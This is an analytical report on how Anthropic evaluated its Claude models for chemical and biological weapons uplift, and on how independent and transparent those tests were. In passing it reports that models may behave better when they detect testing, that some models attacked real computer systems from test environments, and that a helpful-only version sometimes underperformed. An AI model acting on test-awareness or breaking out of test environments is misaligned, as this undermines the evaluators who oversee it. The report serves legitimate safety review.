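Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median uplift grade of 2, the same as Mythos Preview. Those who had also tested Mythos 5 rated it equal to or worse than that model. Of the three chemistry experts, two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Their grades span most of the scale, so an average would be misleading. The experts may have used different scenarios, ways of questioning the model or standards, but three grades are too few to tell which explains the gap. No expert had yet given any model the top grade.

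The new exercise was defensive. Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation, paired five PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models and gave them 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Independent experts graded all five teams.

The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall. But the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded, and Anthropic agreed, that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists kept a small advantage because they could spot technical problems that the model missed.

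This is the evidence most relevant to the new CB-2 definition, which is about doing without a specialist, and it is worrying but limited. There were only five teams, and none worked without the model, so the generalists might have done nearly as well on their own. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but none of them tried. Anthropic framed the exercise as a comparison with world-leading specialists but did not say that the plant-disease specialists were world-leading. The exercise also involved defending a crop on paper, which is a different problem from building a weapon.

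Anthropic gave more weight to Mythos 5.1's errors. In addition to the two weaknesses of Mythos 5, it named two others that kept the new model below CB-2. Mythos 5.1 sometimes misrepresented the findings of scientific papers, and it was bad at judging how much technical detail a task needed. Experts found that some of its quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model usually found these errors, while others carried them forward.

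Anthropic listed the failure to challenge a user's assumptions among the disqualifying faults, but a group of its own STEM Fellows, who joined the red-teaming for the first time, reported that the model pushed back on weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad. Still, their plans were only marginally feasible, and they found they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

Another problem is that the testers generally worked with an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. Such a version is supposed to show the most a model can do, but this one occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology, and Anthropic suspected that its errors of judgement were more pronounced than the finished model's. If so, the red-teaming exaggerated the weaknesses that the CB-2 decision is based on. Anthropic observed similar faults in the finished model and kept its conclusion,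 with modestly reduced confidence.

In the automated tests, Mythos 5.1 passed the thresholds on both long virology tasks and on the virology questions with images, as earlier models had. It also matched the best of 57 people drawn from the top of the US job market on a task set by Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to engineer gene therapies. Anthropic considers such results necessary but not sufficient for a CB-2 finding. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, criticizes the CB-2 tests for drifting from formal tests to "largely vibe checks", and attributes this to models passing the formal ones.

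Anthropic stated in its summary that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, which concern known weapons, but wrote in the fuller discussion that it is difficult to be completely confident whether a model has passed that threshold. It rated the remaining risk from known weapons as low, up from "very low" in April.

### Were there enough experts?

In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR agreed with the conclusion, judging from the public evidence that the model was unlikely to have crossed CB-2. It objected that the finding depended too much on the subjective views of very few people, perhaps fewer than ten, and urged Anthropic to recruit more.

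This complaint is partly justified. If a third of all qualified experts would give a model the top grade of 4, which was the April mark for CB-2, a panel of nine would still fall short of the required three about 38% of the time. A panel that small could therefore easily miss a model right at the mark. But there would be only about a 3% chance that none of the nine gave a 4, and none did. No expert gave a 4 across several panels and models, which is fairly good evidence that Mythos 5.1 was not near the April mark. The evidence is much weaker for chemistry, where there were only three experts and they disagreed. A larger panel also would not help if the scale is a poor measure of whether a model can replace a specialist.

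MCNAIR also worried that slow expert testing will not keep up with faster models, and criticised Anthropic for introducing no new automated CB-2 test since 28 May. It identified Dyno's sequence-design task as the newest, but that task was already in the April system card. The September card contains a second Dyno task, on predicting how gene-therapy components behave, that the April card lacks. So MCNAIR seems to have the wrong test or the wrong date, though its point about the pace of new tests may still be right.

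Another objection was that Anthropic may have given the model too little computing time on the sequence-design task. People had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours and one million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. MCNAIR priced those tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. It estimated that people received 2 to 10 times the model's resources, but its prices imply 6 to 15 times if wages and tokens are the only costs.

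Anthropic had tried a more generous version, with a 24-hour limit, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. This suggests MCNAIR was right that the standard version understates the model, although the improvement may have come from the earlier reports rather than the extra time. A higher score probably would not have changed the decision, because Anthropic did not base its CB-2 finding on a low score in this task.

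MCNAIR's most serious criticism was that no outside body had checked the decision. Anthropic had let outsiders assess a version of Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as its ability to automate AI research, but it disclosed no comparable assessment for chemical and biological weapons. The experts who graded scenarios and the organisation that ran the team exercise supplied evidence, but Anthropic interpreted it. MCNAIR wanted, at a minimum, an outside assessor who could see all the unpublished data and ask questions. That would be cheaper than a new trial and would address the results that are hardest to interpret from the public account, such as the chemistry grades.

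Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the review in public.

### Mythos 5.2 and the next threshold

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. The same underlying model is available to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for the less restricted Mythos version.

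The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's main results from a team exercise larger than the one for Mythos 5.1. Teams had 16 hours, and 16 participants worked on each of two scenarios. Graders estimated that the reports teams wrote with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 responses, 27 described the task as impossible in the time without the model.

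If 16 hours is two working days, the saving was about sevenfold, up from about fourfold with Opus 5.5. These figures rest on graders' guesses about work that nobody did, but the increase is large. The quality of the reports was much less impressive, and none, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The highest-rated report came from a team with expertise in the subject. Anthropic again found subtle but pervasive failures of judgement, including a tendency to overestimate the originality of small variations on existing work. Some of the teams' difficulties came from the software around the model, so better software might raise the scores without any change to Claude.

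Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed, since a modest improvement was unlikely to have made the difference. But Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and reasonably doubted that this way of testing would catch a sudden change in advance. Anthropic had numerical marks for judging the results of the virology trial in November 2025 and the experts' grades in April 2026. In September it again published the red-teaming grading scale but gave no such mark, and based its argument on a list of the model's weaknesses. Such a list can justify a decision about this model, but it doesn't establish how much better the next one would have to be for Anthropic to decide differently.

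## Who designed, staffed and graded the tests, and how independent were they?

Outsiders designed, staffed or graded each of the ten biological tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic chose those outsiders. In the uplift trial, it also set the thresholds and drew the conclusions. Deloitte, which graded the trial, agreed a few months later to offer Claude to its whole workforce. For other risks, Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit AI evaluation organisation, read unpublished material and publish its own criticisms, but none of those reviews covers the biological evidence.

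### Who did what

| Organisation | What it is | Main jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Scientific | US biosecurity consultancy | 2023: wrote questions, red-teamed Claude and held workshops on misuse |
| Deloitte | Global accounting and consulting firm | 2025: graded the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 trials, red-teamed models, wrote the knowledge questions, helped develop the long virology tasks, and designed the Opus 4.5 trial |
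| SecureBio | Biosecurity non-profit | From 2025: wrote the virology questions with images, the creative biology questions and the test involving suppliers' safety checks, and helped develop the long virology tasks |
| Signature Science | US scientific consultancy and government contractor | 2025: helped develop the long virology tasks |
| Faculty.ai | British AI company | 2025: helped develop the computational biology tasks and analysed the models' work on them |
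| Sepal AI | Company that supplies specialists to AI developers | 2025: supplied participants for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 trials |
| Mercor | Company that finds skilled contractors for AI developers | 2025: supplied participants for the Opus 4 trial |
| Dyno Therapeutics | Gene-therapy company that uses AI | 2026: set two tasks for the Mythos models |
| Anthropic | Developer of Claude | Throughout: defined the threats, supplied the models, interpreted the results and published them; its employees also took part in one trial |

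Deloitte had the widest role of any outside firm. Of the ten tests Anthropic listed for Opus 4, Deloitte helped with four: the uplift trial, the main red-teaming, the long virology tasks and the knowledge questions. SecureBio also helped with four, including the same virology tasks. The other three came from Faculty.ai, the research organisation FutureHouse and a single unnamed expert.

Because Deloitte did so much of the testing, its tests are a weaker check on one another than they appear. The uplift trial and the red-teaming both suggested that Opus 4 was well ahead of Sonnet 4, but they could share the same error. If Deloitte's specialists were wrong about which steps in a weapons project are hardest, that mistake could affect the rubric, the conversations with the model and the knowledge questions.

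SecureBio's tests are a better check because other people wrote them, and they showed a much smaller improvement. On the creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41%, a difference well within the margins Anthropic gave. On the virology questions with images, Opus 4 was only slightly better than the older model. Deloitte's graders may still have been right, because both SecureBio tests measure what a model can answer by itself, and a model could become much better at helping people write plans without knowing much more biology. But the evidence for a large jump came mainly from tests Deloitte was involved in.

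### How Gryphon became part of Deloitte

Deloitte acquired its biosecurity testers by buying Gryphon, which Deloitte says had worked on health, safety and security problems since 2005. Casagrande told the Senate forum in December 2023 that Anthropic had approached Gryphon to red-team its models. By then, Gryphon was also building tests for several other AI developers.

Deloitte (2024) announced on 29 April 2024 that it had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon and that Gryphon's team would join it. According to Washington Technology's *Deloitte acquires public health research firm* (2024), the buyer was Deloitte's government and public services practice, which wanted to do more work for federal agencies on detecting and responding to infectious disease. The firms did not disclose the price.

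Some of the people who red-teamed Claude in 2023 probably also worked on the 2025 tests. Anthropic does not name them and describes the later red-teamers only as Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience.

The purchase made the testers more independent in one respect. A small consultancy can come to depend on a few AI developers for its income, whereas losing Anthropic's testing work would barely affect Deloitte. But Deloitte also has many other things it could buy from Anthropic or sell alongside Anthropic's products.

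### Six tests of independence

A test's independence depends on who designed, staffed and graded it, not just on whether an outside firm took part. A single trial can be independent in some of these respects and not in others. The details for the Opus 4 trial follow.

| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the testers? | Anthropic | Why it chose Deloitte, and whether it considered other firms |
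| Who paid? | Anthropic contracted the participants and presumably paid Deloitte | The fees and the terms of the contracts |
| Who set the task and the threshold? | Anthropic set the thresholds, and Deloitte updated the rubric | Who wrote the task, and whether Anthropic had to approve the new rubric |
| Who saw the raw data? | Deloitte's graders saw the plans, and Anthropic had the scores | Whether anyone else saw individual plans or scores |
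| Who drew the conclusion? | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Which outside experts Anthropic consulted, and what they advised |
| Who could publish without consent? | Anthropic | Whether Deloitte may publish anything about the trial |

The original version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance and approved by the company's board. Anthropic dropped this approach in October 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often, according to the list of revisions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). That reason is sensible, but the change meant that the 2.8× and 5× thresholds could come from Anthropic's own threat analysis without the board approving them first.

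Outsiders had more influence over the thresholds in some of the other tests. For the computational biology tasks, Anthropic's partners helped choose the upper and lower thresholds, and specialists from Faculty.ai read through the models' work with Anthropic's staff. For the virology questions with images, Anthropic used the expert average from SecureBio's paper as the threshold. Other major developers use the same questions, which they and Anthropic share through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic would find it difficult to adjust that threshold quietly to suit a particular model.

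Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results from the public but said it shared its "complete assessment" with its red-teaming and pre-release testing partners. The US and UK government institutes tested Opus 4 themselves, and Anthropic promised them a minimally redacted copy of its report on the model's capabilities. Several outside bodies could therefore question Anthropic's reasoning about the uplift trial, but there is no public record of whether they did or what they thought of it. It is also unclear whether the assessment included the individual plans and scores, which anyone checking Deloitte's grading would need.

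Anthropic says that it also consulted external experts on the final results, but doesn't name them or say whether any of them disagreed.

Anthropic's current policy promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, but it does not extend that promise to contractors such as Deloitte. A contract may well allow Deloitte to speak, but readers cannot tell whether the firm's silence means it agrees with Anthropic's account.

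The trial was Anthropic's own, with outside participants and Deloitte as the outside grader. Outside grading had some value because it prevented Anthropic's staff from rating a plan as better or worse than it looked. But Anthropic set the 2.8× threshold and decided that 2.53× was too close to it, and those choices would have been Anthropic's however independent the grader was.

An outside opinion matters most when a conclusion suits the company, so it would have been more valuable on Sonnet 4 than on Opus 4. Keeping Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards was convenient for Anthropic, and the evidence for doing so was weaker. Putting Opus 4 under stricter safeguards burdened the company, so there is little reason to suspect it of exaggerating the danger.

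### Deloitte's business with Anthropic

On 6 October 2025, Anthropic and Deloitte announced that Deloitte would make Claude available to more than 470,000 employees worldwide, Anthropic's largest deployment at a single company at the time. Deloitte planned to train and certify 15,000 employees to use Claude, and the companies said they would jointly develop products for regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. Deloitte was now a large customer and business partner of Anthropic, and could expect to earn fees from clients who adopted Claude.

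The announcement came more than four months after the release of Opus 4. The start date of the negotiations is not public, so the dates do not show whether anyone at Deloitte expected a deal when the firm graded the trial. It is also not known whether the graders had any contact with the deal's negotiators, though in a firm of that size they could easily have had none.

The timing is more awkward for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic published that model's results in November 2025, the month after the commercial tie with Deloitte was announced, and Deloitte had designed both the trial and the rubric. The uplift fell just short of the 2× threshold. There is no sign that anybody graded a plan unfairly or wrote the rubric to produce a low score. But a result this close to the threshold depends heavily on small grading decisions, so readers should see any commercial tie reported alongside it rather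 than only in a separate business announcement.

It isn't obvious which result Deloitte's commercial tie to Anthropic would favour. Deloitte sells services built on Claude, so it would presumably like the model to seem safe and have few restrictions. It also sells advice on biosecurity, which gives it some interest in threats seeming serious. In May 2025 its red-teamers reported substantially increased risk in parts of the path to a weapon, and its grades put Opus 4 close to Anthropic's threshold. Neither finding helped Anthropic sell the model. But Deloitte's updated rubric gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a much lower uplift than the old rubric had. Together, these results do not suggest bias in either direction.

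The Opus 4 trial produced only 24 to 30 plans, so Anthropic could address the worry about grading at little cost by hiring a second firm, with which it has no other business, to grade them all again without knowing who had used Claude. Anthropic has not said whether Deloitte's graders knew.

The recruiters, Sepal AI and Mercor, sell their services to AI developers, so they depend on companies like Anthropic far more than Deloitte does. Their ties matter less than Deloitte's, though, because Anthropic describes them only as sources of participants and mentions no role for them in grading. They would influence the result mainly through whom they recruited and how motivated those people were.

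Anthropic's conditions for people who review its Risk Reports are a useful comparison, although they do not apply to firms that run tests. Deloitte would clearly meet the condition that reviewers not depend entirely on AI developers, while the recruiters might not. Individual reviewers and everyone above them in their organisation must also have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. The financial condition is harder to apply. Anthropic does not say whether a partnership to develop products with Claude would count as a financial interest, though on an ordinary reading it probably should.

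Anthropic lists the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and METR as examples of "independent organizations" that have tested its models. The list includes none of the contractors.

### How METR reviewed other risks

METR's reviews show how much more an outsider can say publicly under a different arrangement. The first review concerned Opus 4. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions. METR could read the passages removed from the public version, and Anthropic asked whether removing them was appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic finished its main draft on 20 August, then edited it further in response to the reviews. METR therefore saw unpublished evidence about this risk from Opus 4 only a few months after the uplift trial, which had tested a different risk.

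Two more reviews followed in 2026. In one, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might undermine the work of an organisation that used it. METR received an unredacted copy and reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

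METR's main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, and METR thought this could have weakened the results. It also pointed to some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

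The other review, by METR, was much more critical. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR wrote of the section on this risk, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents and questions that weren't detailed enough, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

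METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The conclusion was therefore probably right, but Anthropic had not shown that it was. No comparably clear outside assessment is available for the Opus 4 uplift trial, even though that trial also had few participants and relied on thresholds that Anthropic had not explained.

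METR wrote in the appendix to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic provided a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence. It published its review of the original report alongside a second review of the planned corrections, so that Anthropic's later improvements would not hide the original problems.

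The missing survey answer was a small mistake, but someone reading only Anthropic's summary could not have found it. Anthropic's biological results also contain small discrepancies, such as two different averages for critical failures in the Opus 4.5 group. A reviewer with the scores could probably explain the difference in an afternoon.

METR is not completely separate from Anthropic either, because Anthropic chose to work with it and decided what to share. METR relies on donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models. Unlike Deloitte, METR drew its own conclusions and could publish them even when they embarrassed Anthropic.

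### Why the biological sections went without a review

The February 2026 Risk Report covered sabotage by AI models, automated research, and both known and novel chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the section on automated research and, separately, the sabotage report. Neither review covered weapons. MCNAIR's review of Claude Mythos 5.1 did cover them, but MCNAIR could see only what Anthropic had published.

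No one with access to the unpublished evidence published a review of the section on novel weapons, the risk that Anthropic rated highest of the four and was least sure about. Anthropic rated that risk low but with "substantial uncertainty". It rated the other three "very low", in two cases adding "but not negligible".

One likely reason is that METR mainly studies what AI systems can do on their own, while judging a weapons assessment requires biologists. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it could divide a report among several reviewers by speciality, as long as at least one of them saw each part. It could therefore ask METR to review the sections on autonomy and a biosecurity organisation to review the rest.

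Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this requirement, so Anthropic could decide that a model had crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, without having to let an outsider examine its reasoning. The company commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but that review is not meant to judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were correct.

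The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's board. Since 29 April 2026 it has been able to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers. A requested review may be public or private. In the full process, reviewers have about 30 days to comment, and Anthropic may withhold from them only what the law or its legal rights require. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

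### The August 2026 Risk Report

The Trust had its first chance to use this power with the Risk Report Anthropic published on 14 August 2026, which covered its models up to 15 July. The Next Web and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, both say the Trust had not requested a review, but neither gives a reason. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should request one next time at the latest, and The Next Web put an outside review first among the things that would settle doubts about the report.

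The August report did include a review of its misalignment section, written by Claude. Anthropic gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. After 24 minutes, the model produced a generally favourable assessment with three criticisms, including that Anthropic had redacted an important incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The review was useful, and the model had access to more internal material than most outsiders could expect. But the review didn't cover biology, and Anthropic trained the model, chose the question and controlled what it could read.

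An outsider would have had plenty to examine in the biological sections. For novel weapons, Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic multiplied three estimates. It put the chance that a given group would attempt such a weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt would produce something much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%. If an attempt succeeded, it put the chance of the weapon's release, deliberate or accidental, at 5% to 20% per decade. For one group, the result is:

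- **Lowest:** 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000 per decade
- **Highest:** 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500 per decade

For ten such groups, these estimates give the overall figures Mowshowitz quotes, which run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thought several of the estimates were too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and that even 1 in 50 was too optimistic given how uncertain the calculation was.

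An outside biosecurity expert could be most useful in reviewing judgements like these. A reviewer could ask why Anthropic put the chance of an attempt at no more than 10%, or how many groups it had in mind, without knowing how to make a weapon. The reviewer could also discuss the answers in public with little risk of helping an attacker.

Mowshowitz was also uneasy about Anthropic's control over its own thresholds. One worry was that the revised CB-2 threshold considers only whether a model can replace a specialist and ignores other ways the model could help. Mowshowitz expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic would find a way to change or avoid the threshold. Mowshowitz also thought it likely that Anthropic would strengthen its safeguards for a model that was obviously risky but technically below the threshold. Changes to the policy need the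 board's approval, after consultation with the Trust, but no outside expert has to agree that a new threshold is as good as the old one.

The biological classifiers had not run for eleven months on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that many of the outside vendors who vetted people on those platforms could not have screened out even an attacker with basic training. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low. A reviewer who had read only the February report would also have missed the problem, because Anthropic had not treated those platforms as a source of risk.

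### Should a developer choose its own testers?

There are practical reasons to use contractors. A developer can give them helpful-only models and unfinished versions that it would be reluctant to give to an organisation it had no agreement with. A contract can also require them to keep dangerous results secret and to report within days, while the developer can still delay a release or strengthen its safeguards. METR's review of the February sabotage report appeared in March, when people had been using the model for weeks. The Active Site laboratory trial took more than a year. Neither timetable would have helped Anthropic decide what to do with Opus 4 in May 2025.

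Giving outsiders access to unprotected models also creates risks. In a series of incidents, models attacked real computer systems from test environments run by other organisations. Anthropic then asked every outside body that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The request is reasonable, but each new condition also gives Anthropic more control over who can test its models.

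The weakness of contracted testing is that the developer decides what to ask. Even if Deloitte graded the plans carefully, the public would still have no outside opinion on whether 2.8× was a sensible threshold or whether groups of 8 to 10 people were large enough. A contractor that wants more work also has a reason not to raise awkward questions its client did not ask. There is no evidence that Deloitte held back in this way, but METR's review of the automated research section shows what a reviewer can find when allowed to criticise the whole argument.

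Outsiders can also be better at finding weaknesses. According to Mowshowitz, the August report suggests that the UK AI Security Institute was much better than Anthropic's other methods at finding new ways around Claude's safeguards. A METR staff member who probed Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own models found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

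No tester has had both full access and complete independence from Anthropic. The government institutes come closest because taxpayers fund them, but they can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets them. MCNAIR needed no permission to review the Mythos 5.1 decision, but it had no unpublished data. RAND paid for its own trial in 2023, but it tested models with their safeguards in place.

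The Active Site trial is probably the best example of how developers could pay for a trial without controlling it, since Anthropic helped fund it but had no authority over the design. But this arrangement is too slow to use for every new model.

For decisions about a release, it makes more sense to keep the contractors and add a reviewer. Anthropic's existing rules already allow the Trust to ask for a public review of only the biological sections of the next Risk Report, by biosecurity experts who do no other business with the company. Besides the unredacted report, those experts would need the individual scores, the rubrics and the reasons for each threshold, which the report may not contain. Anthropic says it expects to spend some time answering reviewers' questions, but it has not promised to hand over the underlying data.

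## How much of the results did Anthropic publish?

Anthropic published the average scores from the Claude Opus 4 trial, the thresholds it used and the names of its contractors. It withheld material that could help an attacker, such as the rubric, but also left out harmless details, including the exact group sizes and the meaning of "±". Those gaps make the result hard to check. Anthropic still published more about its biological tests than its competitors did in 2025, and its later system cards filled some of the gaps.

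### What is public and what is not

Anthropic's account of the trial takes up little more than a page of a 124-page system card.

| Who has access | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Average scores, uplift ratios, the 2.8× and 5× thresholds, groups of "8–10", the two-day limit, the names of Deloitte, Sepal AI and Mercor, and charts of raw scores and critical failures |
| Outside testing partners | The "complete assessment", including thresholds and results that Anthropic considers sensitive |
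| US and UK government institutes | A minimally redacted copy of Anthropic's internal report on the model's capabilities |
| Not public | The rubric, the plans, the red-teamers' reports, the analysis behind the thresholds, a table of individual scores, the meaning of "±", exact group sizes, and the qualifications of participants and graders |

Anthropic does not list what the "complete assessment" contains, so its partners may have seen some of the items in the last row. Anthropic published an outline of its threat model, but not the analysis it used to derive the 2.8× and 5× figures from that outline.

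Anthropic's decision-makers also saw somewhat different numbers from the public, because the internal report covered every snapshot of the model, while the system card mostly covers the released version. Some published scores may therefore be lower than the ones Anthropic based its decision on, and readers cannot tell by how much.

### Which omissions protect anyone?

Anthropic says it withholds information because some of its thresholds and results for weapons tests are sensitive, but it does not specify which ones. It does not claim that sample sizes or graders' qualifications are sensitive, so it has given no reason for leaving those out.

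| Omitted item | Would it help an attacker? | What Anthropic could safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Yes, because it lists what a good plan needs | The number of points and possible critical failures |
| Participants' plans | Yes | Nothing beyond the scores |
| Red-teamers' reports | Partly, because they identify where the model helps most | The overall judgement and the number of experts |
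| Analysis behind the thresholds | Partly, if it describes attacks in detail | The calculation that links uplift to risk |
| Individual scores | Hardly | All of them, without names |
| Lowest and highest possible score | No | Both numbers |
| Exact group sizes and the meaning of "±" | No | Both |
| Participants' and graders' qualifications | No | Degrees and years of experience, without names |
| Whether graders knew who had used Claude | No | A yes or no |
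| When Anthropic chose the thresholds | No | The date |

A full list of individual scores would let outsiders calculate the margin of error for themselves. Attackers would learn from a very high score that the model had given somebody a nearly complete plan, which might encourage them to try it. But the list would add little encouragement, because Anthropic had already published the large rise in the average score and one employee's 91% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

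Anthropic's later disclosures are good evidence that it could have safely published more details about the Opus 4 trials. For the Mythos Preview trials in April 2026, it published the exact number of people in each group, their working hours, and the number of points and possible critical failures on a rubric. If publishing those details was safe for a much more capable model, it was also safe for Opus 4.

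Anthropic was right to keep the rubric and the red-teamers' reports private. A detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan is close to a checklist for making one, and the points for each step may reveal which steps are hardest. When a developer withholds such details, though, McCaslin and colleagues want a statement from an independent body that has seen them. The system card contains no such statement about the uplift trial.

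### Epoch AI's criticism

In their June 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg compared the biological tests of eight developers. They found that readers could properly interpret only the published question sets, which usually came with examples. These sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on most of them, so they had become some of the least useful tests.

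The Opus 4 trial was their main example of an opaque test. They could not tell where its thresholds came from or how the rubric worked. They pointed out that the 5× threshold made sense only if scores could exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not given the scale's range. The description was so short that they were unsure whether participants had to plan how to get access to a laboratory. This matters because sceptics regard access to equipment as one of the main obstacles to an attack.

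Ho and Berg accepted that safety explains some of the secrecy. They asked whom the tests are meant to inform, since the answer affects what a developer should disclose. But they did not think safety could explain why developers left out the range of possible scores, who the red-teamers were, or how hard testers had tried to get the best performance from a model. Their complaint about red-teamers applies only partly to Anthropic, which named Deloitte but did not say how many red-teamers there were or what qualifications they had.

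Ho and Berg's deeper concern was that developers have a reason to test or report too little, because finding a dangerous capability means extra work to add safeguards. Readers had to take the results on trust, even from the developers that disclosed the most. Ho and Berg suggested putting more trust in tests by government institutes, SecureBio and RAND.

A developer has an incentive to play down the danger of its models, but one that wants new regulation, as Anthropic did in 2023, may also gain from making them sound dangerous. Publishing sample sizes and grading methods would help readers detect bias in either direction.

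Ho and Berg also saw limits to relying on outsiders, who test less often and may not get a new model before its release. Developers rarely run their private tests on one another's models, so nobody knew, for example, how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial, although Ho and Berg considered it broadly as capable as Opus 4.

Ho and Berg still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in applying ASL-3 safeguards. The tests were not strong evidence that the model would enable amateurs to make weapons, but they did not rule it out. Ho and Berg also found that Anthropic disclosed the most of the eight companies. It reported ten biological tests for Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, and gave more detail about each. Ho and Berg found no published information about biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

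### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard, STREAM, for what a developer should disclose. Its eight authors consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Two of the eight worked at SecureBio, which wrote some of the tests Anthropic uses.

The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, how the test was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the comparison with people, and the interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For example, a developer earns half a point for giving a suitable margin of error. To earn the full point, it must also state how many times it ran the test.

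No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to certain kinds of test. Three apply only when people grade the test, and three only when a model does. Another three apply only when the developer compares the tested model with people, and two only when it does not. A test with human grading and a human comparison must meet 28 − 3 − 2 = 23 criteria. McCaslin and colleagues think a report allows independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion that applies. This standard is demanding, but it covers only the reporting, so a poor test can meet it if the developer describes the test properly.

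In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, later applied it to reports from spring 2025. They found that Anthropic's report on Opus 4 at least partly met no more than 11 of 23 criteria for any single test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the developers could not have used it as a checklist.

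For most tests, two of the three graders assessed the reports separately, then settled their differences with the third. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Still, all three had helped write the standard, and they acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

Reed and colleagues found no example questions in any of the three reports. They singled out Anthropic's 33 questions about biological weapons because readers cannot tell whether these test memory for facts or the ability to reason and plan. They suggested publishing one example with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI had done in its 2024 study.

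No developer had explained what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic came closer than most by publishing a threshold for many of its tests. But Opus 4 passed the rule-in threshold on only one of two long virology tasks, and Anthropic did not explain what it would have concluded if the model had passed both.

### Applying the standard to the uplift trial

The first version of STREAM does not cover uplift trials, so Reed and colleagues did not score this one. Many of STREAM's criteria still fit it, and the grades below come from applying 13 of the main ones to Anthropic's account. Another reader might grade some differently.

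| Criterion | What Anthropic disclosed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Threat the test is about | The type of attacker, the kind of weapon and the limits of a written test | Satisfied |
| What a high or low score means | Two thresholds, but not how or when it chose them | Partly satisfied |
| Example of the task and an answer | Neither | Not satisfied |
| Origin and checking of the rubric | Deloitte updated it; no account of any checks | Partly satisfied |
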